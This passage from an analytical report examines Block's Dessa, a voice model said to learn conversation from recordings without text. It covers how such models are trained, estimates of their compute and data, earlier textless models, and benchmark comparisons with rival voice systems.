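Dessa also does badly on a test from the March essay, in which Dorsey and Botha think every company should ask what it understands that is genuinely hard to understand. Block's answer is its record of payments between millions of merchants and consumers. This gives it an obvious advantage in deciding who can repay a loan, but not in teaching a machine to chat. A telephone company or a podcast network would have a more natural claim to expertise in recorded conversation. Perhaps Block's advantage here is that in 2020 it bought a startup whose staff were good at synthetic speech and wanted to keep working on it.

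### What Block might gain

No executive has given a commercial reason for Dessa, but four possibilities deserve attention.

The reason closest to Dorsey's own words is control over how customers reach Block. In the August letter, he warned that many companies would build on a single AI lab that "owns the model, the interface, and the economics". If people start asking another company's general assistant to send money or find a loan, that assistant could choose the provider, and Cash App would become one option among many. Block also describes speech as the most natural interface to any intelligence. Given both statements, building its own voice model looks like a way to keep customers talking to Block.

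However, Block can own an interface without owning the model behind it. Moneybot, the assistant inside Cash App, belongs to Block whichever company's model generates its answers, and Block could use another company's voice model in the same way. Owning the voice model would protect Block if a supplier raised its prices, changed the voice or withdrew the service, but Block could get much of the same protection by being ready to switch suppliers, which is already its policy.

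Outsiders have raised cost as a possible reason. IT之家 suggested that a model that can run on a customer's own device could let Block offer merchants and consumers more voice products at lower cost. Block's management said in August that its AI budgets were rising, but didn't mention voice.

If the lab costs $10 million a year and a supplier would charge five cents a minute for a comparable voice, Block would need to use its own model for roughly 200 million minutes a year to break even. That is a little over three minutes for each of Cash App's 60 million active users. Block's own running costs would raise the figure, but a popular service could plausibly reach it.

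The calculated saving is uncertain. Dessa needs a high-end laptop, and few people make payments on one. A product might also need a text model to look up account details or carry out instructions, and Block would have to pay a supplier for that model or run it itself. Block could also avoid a supplier's fees for the voice model by adapting an open one, such as NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, instead of training its own. Saving money might be a good reason to use Dessa now that it exists, but it is a weaker explanation for why Block built it from scratch.

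Selling the technology would follow the example of Buzz and Builderlab. Buzz already has a voice feature, so Block could conceivably charge businesses for the voice of agents that join meetings and talk. But Dorsey says that with Builderlab, Block made tools it needed, used them, and then offered them to others, whereas Block has not said that anyone there uses Dessa for work. Block would also be competing with established specialists such as ElevenLabs, and it has not shown that its model can reliably follow a company's instructions.

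The last possibility is that Block wanted attention, from the public or from people it might hire. Its release page would appeal to researchers, since it names every member of the team, including former interns, and describes the lab as chasing "frontier problems others ignore". Block could also use the model to promote Dorsey's claim that small teams can now do remarkable things, because a tiny group built it with one cabinet of processors. Management did the same with Buzz in August, pointing out that a very small team had built it. However, the page has no job advertisement, and its only specific invitation is to safety researchers.

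The timing allows a partial check on the publicity explanation. Block presented Dessa eleven days before its third-quarter results and about three weeks before the Builderlab event, when investors and journalists would soon be watching the company anyway. If Block wanted to impress investors, the results were the natural place to mention the model again. But Dessa does not appear in the results coverage by Shaju and Srivastava, who interviewed the finance chief, or by 品傳媒, which worked from the shareholder letter. 商傳媒 covered both Dessa and Builderlab in November, but described Builderlab as a platform based on Buzz and listed Dessa separately, next to a restaurant ordering kiosk with AI voice.

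Block may still have mentioned Dessa in the letter, on the earnings call or on stage in San Francisco, since news reports leave out most of what companies say. But if Block had presented it as an important part of its plans, at least one of these reports would probably have included that.

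## How can a model learn to converse from recordings alone?

Researchers outside Block have described several full-duplex models in detail, and many of them use the same basic method. A compression model turns each speaker's side of a recorded conversation into a stream of codes, and a second model learns to predict what comes next in both streams. Dessa may well work this way, but Block has not confirmed it, and there are other ways to model speech.

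### Predicting both sides of a conversation

Digital audio is a long list of numbers, often 24,000 per second. Predicting them one at a time would be too slow, so the first step is to shorten the list. A compression model, or codec, cuts the sound into short slices and replaces each slice with one or more codes from a fixed set. These codes, called audio tokens, play the same role as pieces of words in a text model. Training a codec requires no transcripts. One half of the codec compresses the sound into codes, the other half rebuilds the sound from them, and training adjusts both until the rebuilt sound is close to the original.

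The codec in Josh Talks' *Human-1*, a full-duplex model for Hindi from 2026, converts each second of audio from 24,000 numbers into 100 codes, at 12.5 slices a second with eight codes each. Some speech-only models use much coarser codes. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, used 25 codes a second from a set of only 500, which keep most of what somebody says but probably little about whose voice it is. A model that is supposed to gasp and sigh needs codes that preserve those sounds, so it has to process longer sequences.

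Next, each speaker gets a separate stream, which contains codes for silence when that person isn't talking. Every slice of time therefore has codes for both speakers, and the model can distinguish a listener's "yeah" from one in the middle of the speaker's own sentence.

The model then learns by prediction. Call the speakers A and B, and suppose for simplicity that each slice has one code per speaker, aₜ for A and bₜ for B. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

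L = −Σₜ log P(aₜ, bₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, b₁ … bₜ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gave to the two codes that came next, based on everything both speakers had said up to then. The sum runs over every slice of the recording. Apart from the second speaker, this is the objective used to train ordinary text models.

A model can learn backchannels from the formula even though it has no specific term for them. Suppose that when a speaker pauses after "so I rang the bakery", listeners in the recordings say "mm-hm" one time in five. Each time a listener does, a model that gave "mm-hm" a probability of 20% adds about 1.6 to the loss, while a model that gave it 0.1% adds 6.9. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so a well-trained model will say "mm-hm" roughly as often as people do, and in similar places.

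Interruptions are also patterns across the two streams. One stream fills with speech before the other has gone quiet, and the first speaker trails off a moment later. A model that has learned this pattern can interrupt, and can stop when it is interrupted. A laugh is a run of codes that becomes more likely during or after something funny. Block says nobody taught Dessa to get louder when asked to speak up, which is consistent with learning from recordings, since people in them presumably do the same.

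During a live call, the model generates one stream and the microphone supplies the other. *hertz dev*, Standard Intelligence's 2024 announcement of an open full-duplex model, describes how this can work. Eight times a second, the software compresses the newest slice of the person's speech and feeds it to the model along with the last slice the model produced. The model then produces its next slice. Standard Intelligence usually saw a delay of about 120 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card.

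A model trained this way also learns to predict the person's side of the conversation. *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with eight outputs per slice, four for the user and four for the system, that uses only the system's four when it is running. Learning to predict the user is still useful, because anticipating how the other person's sentence will end helps a model know when to speak. It might also help a model finish the sentence, as Dessa did with the forgotten film title.

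It is harder to let new speech in without disturbing the sentence the model has already begun. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this, both starting from a text model. Blending the two streams at every step gave better answers to spoken questions, but if the model failed to stop when a user interrupted, the user's words could turn its sentence into nonsense. Keeping the user's speech in a separate memory largely prevented this but made the answers worse. Listeners can't tell from Block's clips which approach Dessa takes, because a successful interruption would sound the same with either.

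Audio tokens are not strictly necessary. In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained speech-only models that gradually turn random noise into speech, much as image generators produce pictures. Their main models generated 30 seconds at a time, which would not work for a telephone call without changes because the model would produce half a minute of speech before receiving the reply.

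### Why it is hard to do without text

Block's claim that a spoken word takes up thousands of times more bytes than a written one is correct for uncompressed sound. At 24,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample, one second of audio takes 48,000 bytes. A person speaking at 150 words per minute says 2.5 words per second, so each spoken word takes about 19,000 bytes. A written word takes about six bytes, including the space, so the ratio is roughly 3,200 to one.

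That ratio overstates the difficulty, because most of those bytes describe the exact shape of the sound wave, and the codec discards them. The Human-1 codec needs about 140 bytes a second, or 55 per word, which is only about nine times as many as text. The number of predictions is a better measure of the difficulty. At 100 codes a second, the model must predict 40 codes for every word, whereas a text model needs about four tokens for every three words. Speech therefore takes about 30 times as many predictions. Ramapuram and colleagues report a ratio of 20 for their models.

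Long sequences also limit how much of a conversation a model can process at once. Cuervo and Marxer's models could take in 2,050 tokens, which is 82 seconds of speech at their rate. The same number of text tokens would cover about 1,500 words, or ten minutes of talking. Compressing the speech further doesn't seem to be an easy fix. When Cuervo and Marxer merged common runs of codes into single tokens, their models did worse on language tests, and on one test bigger training runs stopped helping. Ramapuram and colleagues likewise found that dividing speech into longer time steps made every measure worse.

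A second difficulty is that nobody says a word the same way twice. "Bakery" is always spelled with the same six letters, but its sound changes with the speaker, accent, mood and microphone. A speech-only model has to learn that all these sounds are the same word. A text model doesn't have this problem because whoever wrote the text has already sorted the sounds into words.

Conversation also contains fewer facts than writing. People talk about films, so it isn't surprising that Dessa has learned some titles, but they seldom explain photosynthesis to each other. Ramapuram and colleagues point out that speech has no equivalent of Wikipedia, and that extracting general knowledge from it takes a lot of computing.

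Cuervo and Marxer tried to measure how much learning from speech alone handicaps a model overall. They trained more than 50 speech-only models, with between 20 million and 823 million parameters, and compared them with Pythia, a family of open text models. Each test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct one of two options, so guessing would score 50%. In the first test, the options are a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. In the others, they are two endings to a short story, and the wrong ending either comes from a different story or merely makes less sense.

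| Score (%) | Grammar | Staying on topic | Sensible ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM, speech-only (2021) | 54.2 | 66.6 | 53.3 |
| Best of the new speech-only models (2024) | 61.3 | 78.0 | 56.7 |
| Pythia, text, 6.9 billion parameters | 80.0 | 97.5 | 76.2 |
| People | – | 90.2 | 79.9 |

These models had an advantage that Dessa supposedly didn't. Nearly half of their training audio was simple children's stories, generated as text by one machine and converted to speech by another. Training on these stories gave better results than training on the same amount of audiobook speech, probably because each story was short enough to fit in the model's memory.

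The gap also widens with scale. Cuervo and Marxer found that scores rise in proportion to C^γ, where C is compute, the number of calculations used in training. For grammar, γ was 0.066 for text models and 0.021 for speech models. A speech model therefore needs 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400, times more compute to get the same proportional improvement that a text model gets from ten times more. It needs about 500 times more for sensible endings, but only 36 times more for staying on topic. They therefore concluded that the language skills of speech-only models grow up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than those of text models.

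The estimate could be off in either direction. Cuervo and Marxer consider extrapolations from it optimistic, because scores level off as they approach the maximum. But Ramapuram and colleagues note that the study used the same training settings at every scale, which tends to hold back the larger runs, so the handicap may be smaller than it looks.

Apple's own results are not much more encouraging. In April 2026, Ramapuram and colleagues wrote that current speech-only models had about the language skills of a three- or four-year-old child. As they added compute, several measures of sound quality quickly came close to those for real recordings, but resemblance to real language kept improving only gradually. They then trained a model with 16 billion parameters on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It produced emotional speech in several languages and with several speakers, but it could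 not stay coherent for long. It also relied indirectly on text, because part of its input came from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on transcribed audio. They concluded that making such models bigger was impractical without a new way of representing or modelling speech, or some help from text.

Six months later, Block announced that it had "figured it out". It may have found one of the new methods that Apple's researchers were calling for, or Dessa may have the same weakness and the published clips don't expose it. A live conversation can hide this weakness because the other person asks questions, changes the subject and helps keep the conversation coherent, whereas Apple's largest model had to continue on its own for a minute. In one game, Dessa went on guessing after its partner had told it that it had won, which is the sort of mistake one would expect from a model whose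 speech is better than its comprehension.

Human-1 is much better at sounding natural than at following a conversation. Josh Talks asked 130 people to compare its speech with that of real people. They rated its naturalness 4.1 out of 5, against 4.55 for the humans, and usually couldn't choose between the two. Yet only about 53% of its responses fitted what had come before, and only 42% were complete replies. Human-1 also had more help from text than Dessa, because it was adapted from Moshi. We can therefore infer little about how well Dessa follows a conversation from a convincing laugh or a well-timed "yeah".

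### Do Block's figures add up?

Block says its model learned from "hundreds of times fewer words" than a large language model, but doesn't name that model or give an exact number. To estimate the hours of speech, we have to guess which model Block meant and take "hundreds" to mean, say, 300.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens, or 225 billion words. A three-hundredth of that is 750 million words, which would take a little over 80,000 hours to say at 150 words a minute. If Block was thinking of a model like Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, the answer is 50 times larger, or about 4 million hours. Block's claim is consistent with both estimates. The larger seems more likely, because Block writes about language models in the present tense and jokes about the programming languages they have to learn, which sounds more like recent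 models than GPT-3.

Even 4 million hours would not be a record, since the model card for *Hertz-dev* lists 20 million hours of training audio. At the same speaking rate, that is about 180 billion words. If Block had used that much speech, its claim of 200 times fewer words would hold only if it was comparing Dessa with a text model trained on about 48 trillion tokens. Dessa probably learned from less speech than Hertz-dev did.

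However, 300 times fewer words means only ten times fewer predictions if each spoken word takes 30 times as many predictions as a written one. The comparison is also weak evidence about efficiency unless the two models are equally capable.

Block's other striking figure is the single cabinet of 72 graphics processors. Each processor can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Real training runs don't reach that peak, so assume 40% of it. Over a 30-day month, the cabinet would then perform

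72 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ calculations.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and a single cabinet can now do most of that work in a month. The actual training time is unknown, but a week would allow about 4 × 10²² calculations and a year about 2 × 10²⁴.

That should be enough. Researchers usually estimate the calculations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose Dessa has 18 billion parameters, about the most that would fit uncompressed on the smallest M4 Max laptop, and that Block trained it on 4 million hours of speech at 12.5 slices a second. One pass through the data would take about 2 × 10²² calculations, or roughly three days on the cabinet. Predicting several codes per slice and making further passes through the recordings would take longer, but there would be plenty of time for both.

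Hertz-dev provides a check on this. Standard Intelligence's *Introducing hertz-dev*, another version of the announcement, reports that the main part of the model has 6.6 billion parameters and was trained on a single pass through 500 billion tokens. By the same rule, its training also took about 2 × 10²² calculations. Block's hardware claim is therefore easy to believe, and less remarkable than it may sound. The three days cover only a successful run. Most of the lab's computing probably went into finding a method that worked, and Block doesn't say whether it did all of that on the same cabinet.

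Compute alone may not have been enough to make Dessa fluent. One month on the cabinet provides about 460 times the compute used for Cuervo and Marxer's best model. If their trends continued that far, the grammar score would rise from 61% to about 70%, still well short of Pythia's 80%, and the score for sensible endings would rise from 57% to 63%. The score for staying on topic would reach 91%, about the same as people's. This extrapolation is crude and assumes that Block used similar methods, which it may not have. But a model that keeps to the subject, makes odd mistakes and isn't very good at common sense could have produced the clips that Block and Thurairatnam have posted.

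### Where could the recordings come from?

The two-stream method requires each speaker to be on a separate track. *Taking the bitter lesson to heart for speech-to-speech models* (2025), a post by the voice start-up MetaVoice, explains that almost all recorded conversation instead mixes the speakers into one track. If two people talk over each other on a mixed recording, a model can't easily learn who was interrupting.

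Separate tracks usually come from Fisher, a collection of about 2,000 hours of telephone calls between people whom the organisers paired and gave a topic. According to *SLIDE* (2025), which used it to train a dialogue model, Fisher has only 8,000 samples a second. A model trained only on Fisher would sound as though it was on the telephone. Züfle and colleagues write that large collections of two-sided conversation with better audio quality "do not exist", though Josh Talks has since described a private one.

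Many developers therefore use synthetic conversations. Züfle and colleagues used about 2,000 hours of them, and *PersonaPlex* (2026), the paper on NVIDIA's model, describes a large collection in which language models wrote the dialogues and speech synthesisers read them aloud. A model trained on such recordings would be learning language indirectly from a text model, even if it never saw a transcript. Block says it trained Dessa on "nothing but human conversation", which, if true, means it did not use synthetic data.

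Block could have paid people to record conversations. Josh Talks collected 26,000 hours of spontaneous Hindi from 14,695 speakers, with each speaker on a separate track. If each of the two speakers in a conversation were paid $15 an hour, which is a guess, 80,000 hours would cost $2.4 million, which a company of Block's size could easily afford. Four million hours would cost $120 million, far more than anything else about the project suggests Block would spend.

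Block could also have separated the voices in ordinary recordings. *Investigating the Effects of Large-Scale Pseudo-Stereo Data and Different Speech Foundation Model* (2024) describes software that does this and places each voice on its own track. The technique works least well on short backchannels, laughter and overlapping speech, which matter most for learning to converse. In a test by MetaVoice, human judges accepted 92% of the results from the company's separation model but only 55% from the better of two rivals. The clips were no longer than 30 seconds, and MetaVoice was promoting its model, so the results for hours of messy conversation may be worse.

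A cheaper solution is to train the model mostly on mixed recordings, from which it learns the language, and then on a smaller set of two-track recordings, from which it learns turn-taking. Hertz-dev first learned from single-track audio and gained its second track in a later stage. Similarly, *NTPP* (2025) reports training on about 140,000 hours of general speech and then on 2,200 hours from Fisher.

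Block could have recorded or licensed all of Dessa's training data if it came to around 80,000 hours, but if it came to millions, most of it almost certainly began as mixed recordings, such as podcasts or broadcasts. Block's release page labels its demonstrations as having two synchronised speaker tracks, but this isn't evidence about the training data, because anyone who records a person talking to a machine gets the two sides separately. The origin of the recordings also determines whether the speakers could have agreed to this use of their voices.

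### Was Dessa the first?

Cuervo and Marxer trace the idea behind Dessa to 2021, when Lakhotia and colleagues started a project called "textless NLP" (natural language processing without text). They were inspired by the observation that young children learn to talk from sound, which Block also gives as its reason for building Dessa. One part of their model, GSLM, turned speech into codes, a second predicted further codes, and a third turned those back into sound. GSLM could continue a recording, but its grammar was barely better than chance.

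A year later, *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022) presented dGSLM, which it called the first textless model to generate natural-sounding spoken dialogue. The group, mostly at Meta, trained a pair of linked networks, one for each speaker, on the Fisher calls without text or labels. The model produced speech and laughter on both tracks, and its turn-taking was more natural than that of a cascaded voice system, but what the voices said made less sense. The 2024 work on separating voices reports that dGSLM struggled to produce coherent dialogue, and that researchers blamed too little data and poor audio codes. dGSLM also generated both speakers itself, so its samples were simulated conversations rather than live ones with a person.

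Moshi, which Kyutai released in 2024, could talk with people in real time, but it began as a text model. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues describe it in *Moshi* as a "speech-text foundation model". While it talks, it also predicts the text of its own words, which helps keep the speech coherent. Most of its successors depend on text as well. When Züfle and colleagues reviewed full-duplex models in January 2026, dGSLM was the only one they named that didn't have a text model at its core.

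Hertz-dev comes closest to anticipating Dessa. Its main version started with some weights from a text model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Standard Intelligence also released a version that started from random weights and learned entirely from audio, and reported that its method could learn language either way. The announcement includes a live conversation between hertz-dev and a person, but doesn't say which starting point the full-duplex versions used. If a full-duplex version came from the audio-only model, then two years before Dessa, hertz-dev could hold a live conversation without having learned from text. If it came from the main version, as seems more likely for a demonstration, it doesn't count as a precedent because it built on a text model.

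NTPP is another possible rival, since its developers say it follows a "textless learning paradigm", unlike models that need text matched to their training audio. But a model trained without such text can still start from the weights of a text model, so the phrase doesn't establish that NTPP learned from recordings alone.

Block's claim to be first is worded narrowly enough to hold against these earlier models. GSLM and dGSLM couldn't talk with anyone live, and Moshi learned from text. The claim probably holds against hertz-dev too, though partly because it covers only "realistic" conversation, which is a matter of opinion. A stricter critic might not call any model realistic until strangers had talked to it for half an hour, and Block has not let the public do that.

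Before Block built Dessa, Nguyen and colleagues had trained a model on both sides of real conversations, without text, and got it to laugh and take turns. Block therefore overstates when it says that Dessa "creates a different category" of model. If Dessa works as described, Block's achievement was to make such a model fast and coherent enough for a person to talk to, which better-funded laboratories had failed to do.

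## How does Dessa compare with other voice AI?

By early December 2026, there seemed to be no independent tests of Dessa and no accounts from people outside Block who had talked with it, so any comparison depends on recordings that Block chose. Those recordings suggest that Dessa can sound at least as natural as its best-known rivals. But the leading rivals almost certainly have far broader knowledge, and they can use tools and are open to the public.

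### What the recordings show

Block's six clips mostly demonstrate how Dessa sounds. Judging by Block's descriptions, none shows Dessa carrying out a task or coping with a noisy room, and only the one about a forgotten film title tests its factual knowledge. Block writes that Dessa "knows a surprising amount" for a model that learned every fact from sound, but one example isn't enough to judge how much it knows.

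The presentation helps too. Block introduces the life-advice clip with "Here it sounds genuinely empathetic", so listeners know what they are supposed to hear. The subtitles make the speech easier to follow than it would be on the phone.

Dessa's clearest mistake is to keep guessing after it has won the guessing game. This is worse than a wrong guess, though Caffier put it down to the usual limits of AI comprehension. To stop when the game is over, a model has to connect a short remark with what the two speakers were doing. A model that mainly continues the recent pattern will guess again, because another guess usually comes next. Dessa's two instant successes are weaker evidence, since the objects may have been easy to guess.

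Caffier noticed a smaller oddity in the clip of the tired produce picker, which also drew criticism as a racial stereotype. Dessa mentions a newborn son but attributes the tiredness only to its work. A real father might say the same, so this is at most a minor slip.

The conversation with GPT-Live-1 is the only direct comparison with a rival, and Caffier thought ChatGPT sounded "downright robotic" next to Dessa. The difference may well be real, but OpenAI lets developers set GPT-Live-1's tone, pace and style with written instructions, and Block doesn't say which voice or settings it used. OpenAI also sells the model as a helpful assistant, so its restrained tone may be deliberate. A fair test would at least give both models the same role.

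Block hasn't said how many conversations it recorded to get its six clips, so the clips don't show how often Dessa does well. A model that did well in only one conversation in ten would still produce at least six good recordings in a hundred attempts about 94% of the time. A model that did well nine times in ten would need only about seven attempts, and listeners could not distinguish the two models from the published clips. To rank Dessa, testers would have to give every system the same situations, keep all the recordings and hide from the judges which system they were hearing.

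Hands-on accounts would help in the meantime. GPT-Live had one on launch day, from Willison (2026), a programmer who had used it on his phone for a few weeks and called it very impressive. Journalists covering Dessa have had only the clips to describe.

### The main rivals

OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026 as the new voice of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. When a question needs research or careful reasoning, it passes the work to a text model and keeps talking until the answer comes back. Block's complaint that other models wait for people to finish and "then laugh on cue" fairly describes turn-taking systems, but it fits GPT-Live less well because GPT-Live can say "mhmm" while somebody is speaking.

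NVIDIA offers two full-duplex models that anyone can examine. PersonaPlex is an adapted version of Moshi that takes on the role and voice the developer specifies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Voicechat* (2026) describes a larger model, in which an audio encoder feeds a text model with 9 billion parameters, which writes the reply for a speech decoder to voice. This is close to a cascaded voice system, except that the parts form a single model that can listen while it talks. A successor from July, NemotronLabs VoiceChat, can also use tools. NVIDIA's *Real-time Speech to Speech full duplex model for conversational AI* calls it the first open full-duplex model to do so.

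Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to developers in March (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026, *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*). It accepts text, images, video and sound, and can call software functions, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*. Google has since added a newer version, Gemini 3.8 Live.

None of these came first in November on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, an independent ranking. Phonic 1 led with 87.1 points out of 100, followed by Grok Voice 3.0, from SpaceXAI, with 86.9. GPT-Live-1 scored 83.2 with its stronger text model. Dessa was not listed, and a week later it was still missing from the Chinese edition, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. Block has given the public no way to run Dessa, so its absence doesn't count against the model.

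The table compares Dessa with these systems. The percentages for reasoning, timing and customer service come from Artificial Analysis, and the VoiceBench score comes from NVIDIA.

| | Text in training | Full-duplex | Knowledge and tools | Where it runs | Openness | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessa | None, according to Block | Yes | Some facts; no tools shown | High-end Apple laptop | A few safety researchers only | None |
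| GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | Almost certainly | Yes | Web search and tools, through a text model | OpenAI's servers | Closed; app and paid developer access | Reasoning 90%, timing 95%, customer service 75% |
| PersonaPlex | Yes | Yes | Limited knowledge; no tools | The user's own hardware | Open code and weights | Reasoning 19%, timing 91% |
| Nemotron 3 VoiceChat | Yes | Yes | Built-in text model; tools only in the July successor | NVIDIA data-centre processors | Trial for evaluation | Reasoning 27%, timing 53%, VoiceBench 58% |
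| Gemini 3.8 Live | Almost certainly | Unclear | Broad knowledge; tools | Google's servers | Closed; developer access | Reasoning 92%, timing 96%, customer service 30% |
| Phonic 1 | Unclear | Unclear | Strong reasoning; tools | Online service | Paid access | Reasoning 99%, customer service 80% |

GPT-Live-1 and Google's earlier live model almost certainly learned from text, though this is inferred from what they can do. GPT-Live-1 follows written instructions and produces transcripts, and Google's model accepts text, which would be hard without having learned from it.

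### Testing a model's timing

Researchers usually measure conversational timing with Full-Duplex-Bench. They play recorded speech to a model, record its output, and check whether it stays quiet when a speaker pauses, gives backchannels (short responses such as "mm-hm") where people would, and takes its turn promptly. They also check how it responds to an interruption.

The main measure is the takeover rate, the share of recordings in which the model starts its own turn. In the bakery call, the model shouldn't start confirming Saturday while the customer is pausing, but it should take over every time once the customer has finished. A model could score perfectly on pauses by staying silent, or on turn-taking by never stopping talking, so testers need both results.

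The next table gives results for NVIDIA's two models and dGSLM, the textless model from 2022. The results come from *PersonaPlex* and NVIDIA's description of Nemotron. For the last row, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 5.

| | PersonaPlex (released version) | Nemotron 3 VoiceChat | dGSLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over during artificial pauses (lower is better) | 36% | 55% | 93% |
| Takes over during pauses in real conversation (lower is better) | 43% | 69% | 94% |
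| Takes its turn when it should | 91% | 100% | 98% |
| Delay before taking its turn | 0.17 s | 0.26 s | 0.35 s |
| Quality of answers after an interruption | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The results for dGSLM matter most here because dGSLM and Dessa both learned without text. dGSLM took its turn about as reliably as the newer models, but its answers were almost worthless, so prompt turn-taking evidently requires very little understanding. Dessa is surely much better than dGSLM, since it can follow a conversation well enough to supply a film title, but only a test would show how much better.

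Artificial Analysis runs part of Full-Duplex-Bench and combines the results into one percentage, the timing score in the first table. A model can get a high score despite doing badly on one part. If the four parts counted equally, a model that took over in 36% of pauses could still score 91% by being perfect on the other three.

Results also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 beat GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier turn-taking model, by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench. On Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark, the older model scored 96% and GPT-Live-1 scored either 95% or 97%, depending on the text model behind it. This version may be too easy to separate the best systems. StepAudio 3 Realtime scored highest, at 98.9%, but took almost nine seconds to start answering spoken puzzles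 in another Artificial Analysis test.

The benchmark would show whether Dessa's reactions are also well timed in conversations that Block didn't select. The original version would be more useful for this than Artificial Analysis' version, because it compares the timing of a model's backchannels with that of people's. Artificial Analysis' version tests whether a model keeps talking when the user says "mm-hmm", according to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*.

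Neither version of the test would show whether Dessa's sighs sound sincere. Neither would show whether Dessa stays coherent for twenty minutes, because the test plays recordings that can't react to what the model says.

### Testing what a model knows and can do

VoiceBench uses spoken questions to test knowledge and instruction-following. Some questions are open-ended, some are multiple-choice, and some are designed to make the model misbehave. Nemotron 3 VoiceChat averaged 58.1%, which NVIDIA said was the best result for any open full-duplex model. That score is for the text Nemotron writes, not the speech it produces from that text. Dessa doesn't write text, so testers would have to transcribe its spoken answers, and transcription errors could lower its score.

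VoiceBench would be the best check on Block's remark that Dessa knows a surprising amount. A spoken quiz could show whether Dessa has learned only what people chat about, such as films, or also things they rarely explain aloud. But the score would depend little on how Dessa sounds, so an answer in a bored tone could score the same as one in a sympathetic tone.

Artificial Analysis tests reasoning with Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken puzzles. One involves counting the fruits in a list; others involve liars, directions or formal arguments. Three-quarters of the questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random on those and got all the counting questions wrong would score about 38%. PersonaPlex scored 19%, which suggests that it often failed to give a clear answer. It scored 91% on timing, so a model can handle the timing of a conversation well and still do very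 badly on puzzles.

Dessa would probably do badly too, since people rarely give each other logic puzzles in conversation. A low score wouldn't refute anything Block has claimed. A high score would be very surprising for a model that had never seen text, and would be better publicity than another example of Dessa laughing at the right moment.

Customer service is harder to test because the model must also complete a task. τ-Voice simulates a customer calling about a flight, an order or phone service. The model passes if it leaves the company's records in the correct state, regardless of how it sounds. Block has not shown Dessa using tools, so as far as anyone knows, it can't currently take this test.

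GPT-Live-1 relies on a separate text model for part of this work. It completed 75% of the τ-Voice tasks with GPT-6 Astra, but only 59% with Sol, another text model, set to low reasoning effort. Much of its success therefore depends on the text model. Block could also pair Dessa with a text model, which would make the comparison fairer. It would face an extra problem, because GPT-Live-1 receives the text model's answer as text, while a model trained only on speech would need to receive it as audio or learn some other way to take it in.

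### Is this a "GPT3 moment for speech"?

Thurairatnam has described Dessa as a "GPT3 moment for speech". GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Its most important new strength was in-context learning, which meant that a user could type a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern without further training. OpenAI tested this on dozens of tasks with models of eight sizes, and soon afterwards let outside developers build on the largest.

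To justify the comparison, Block would first have to show that people can teach Dessa something new by talking to it. For example, a tester might explain the rules of an invented card game, play two practice rounds and see whether Dessa could manage the third. Block has not published anything like this, and it lists what kinds of in-context learning such models can do as an open research question.

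The existing clips give only limited evidence of what Dessa can do. Dessa speaks louder when asked, which shows that it can follow an instruction. It also plays a guessing game, which shows that it can take part in a simple activity, but people play such games in ordinary conversation, so Dessa may have learned the pattern from its training recordings.

GPT-3 also mattered because it continued a trend of larger models improving at a fairly predictable rate, which gave companies a reason to spend more on the next model. Earlier speech-only models gained much less from added computing. Block may have found a way around this, but it has shown only one model, of unknown size, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

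On present evidence, Dessa is closer to GPT-2 than to GPT-3. In 2019 GPT-2 wrote surprisingly fluent paragraphs that tended to drift off topic, and OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. Dessa's mistakes don't rule out the comparison with GPT-3, which also made plenty of silly ones. Thurairatnam may turn out to be right if he meant only that Dessa would change people's minds about what a model can learn from sound.

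### Where Dessa stands

**Naturalness.** Dessa may be among the most natural-sounding systems, and perhaps the most natural. Besides the clips, some evidence from NVIDIA supports Block's idea that models learn natural speech from real conversation. When NVIDIA prepared PersonaPlex for release, it added 1,217 hours of real telephone calls to the synthetic dialogues, and the model's backchannels became about two-thirds more frequent. NVIDIA changed the synthetic voices at the same time, so the calls may not explain the whole increase. PersonaPlex also kept the language skills it had inherited from a text model, so NVIDIA did not have to give up text to add the manner of real speech.

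Proving that Dessa sounds better than its rivals would take a lot of listening. In *PersonaPlex*, 152 people rated recordings from five systems on a scale from 1 to 5. NVIDIA's model scored 3.90 and Google's 3.72, each with a margin of error of about 0.15, so even 1,216 ratings did not clearly separate them. When a different group judged the released version of NVIDIA's model, it scored 2.95 and Google's model 2.80, so changing the judges can evidently move a score by almost a full point. If Block ever publishes a rating for Dessa, it will mean little unless the same people also rated its rivals.

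People may not prefer the most human-sounding voice for routine errands, where a gasp or a giggle may add little. Artificial Analysis runs a blind test in which volunteers complete the same errand, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unnamed systems and choose the one they prefer. In September, a cascaded voice system from ElevenLabs came fifth out of 21 on the company's *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, ahead of several speech-to-speech models.

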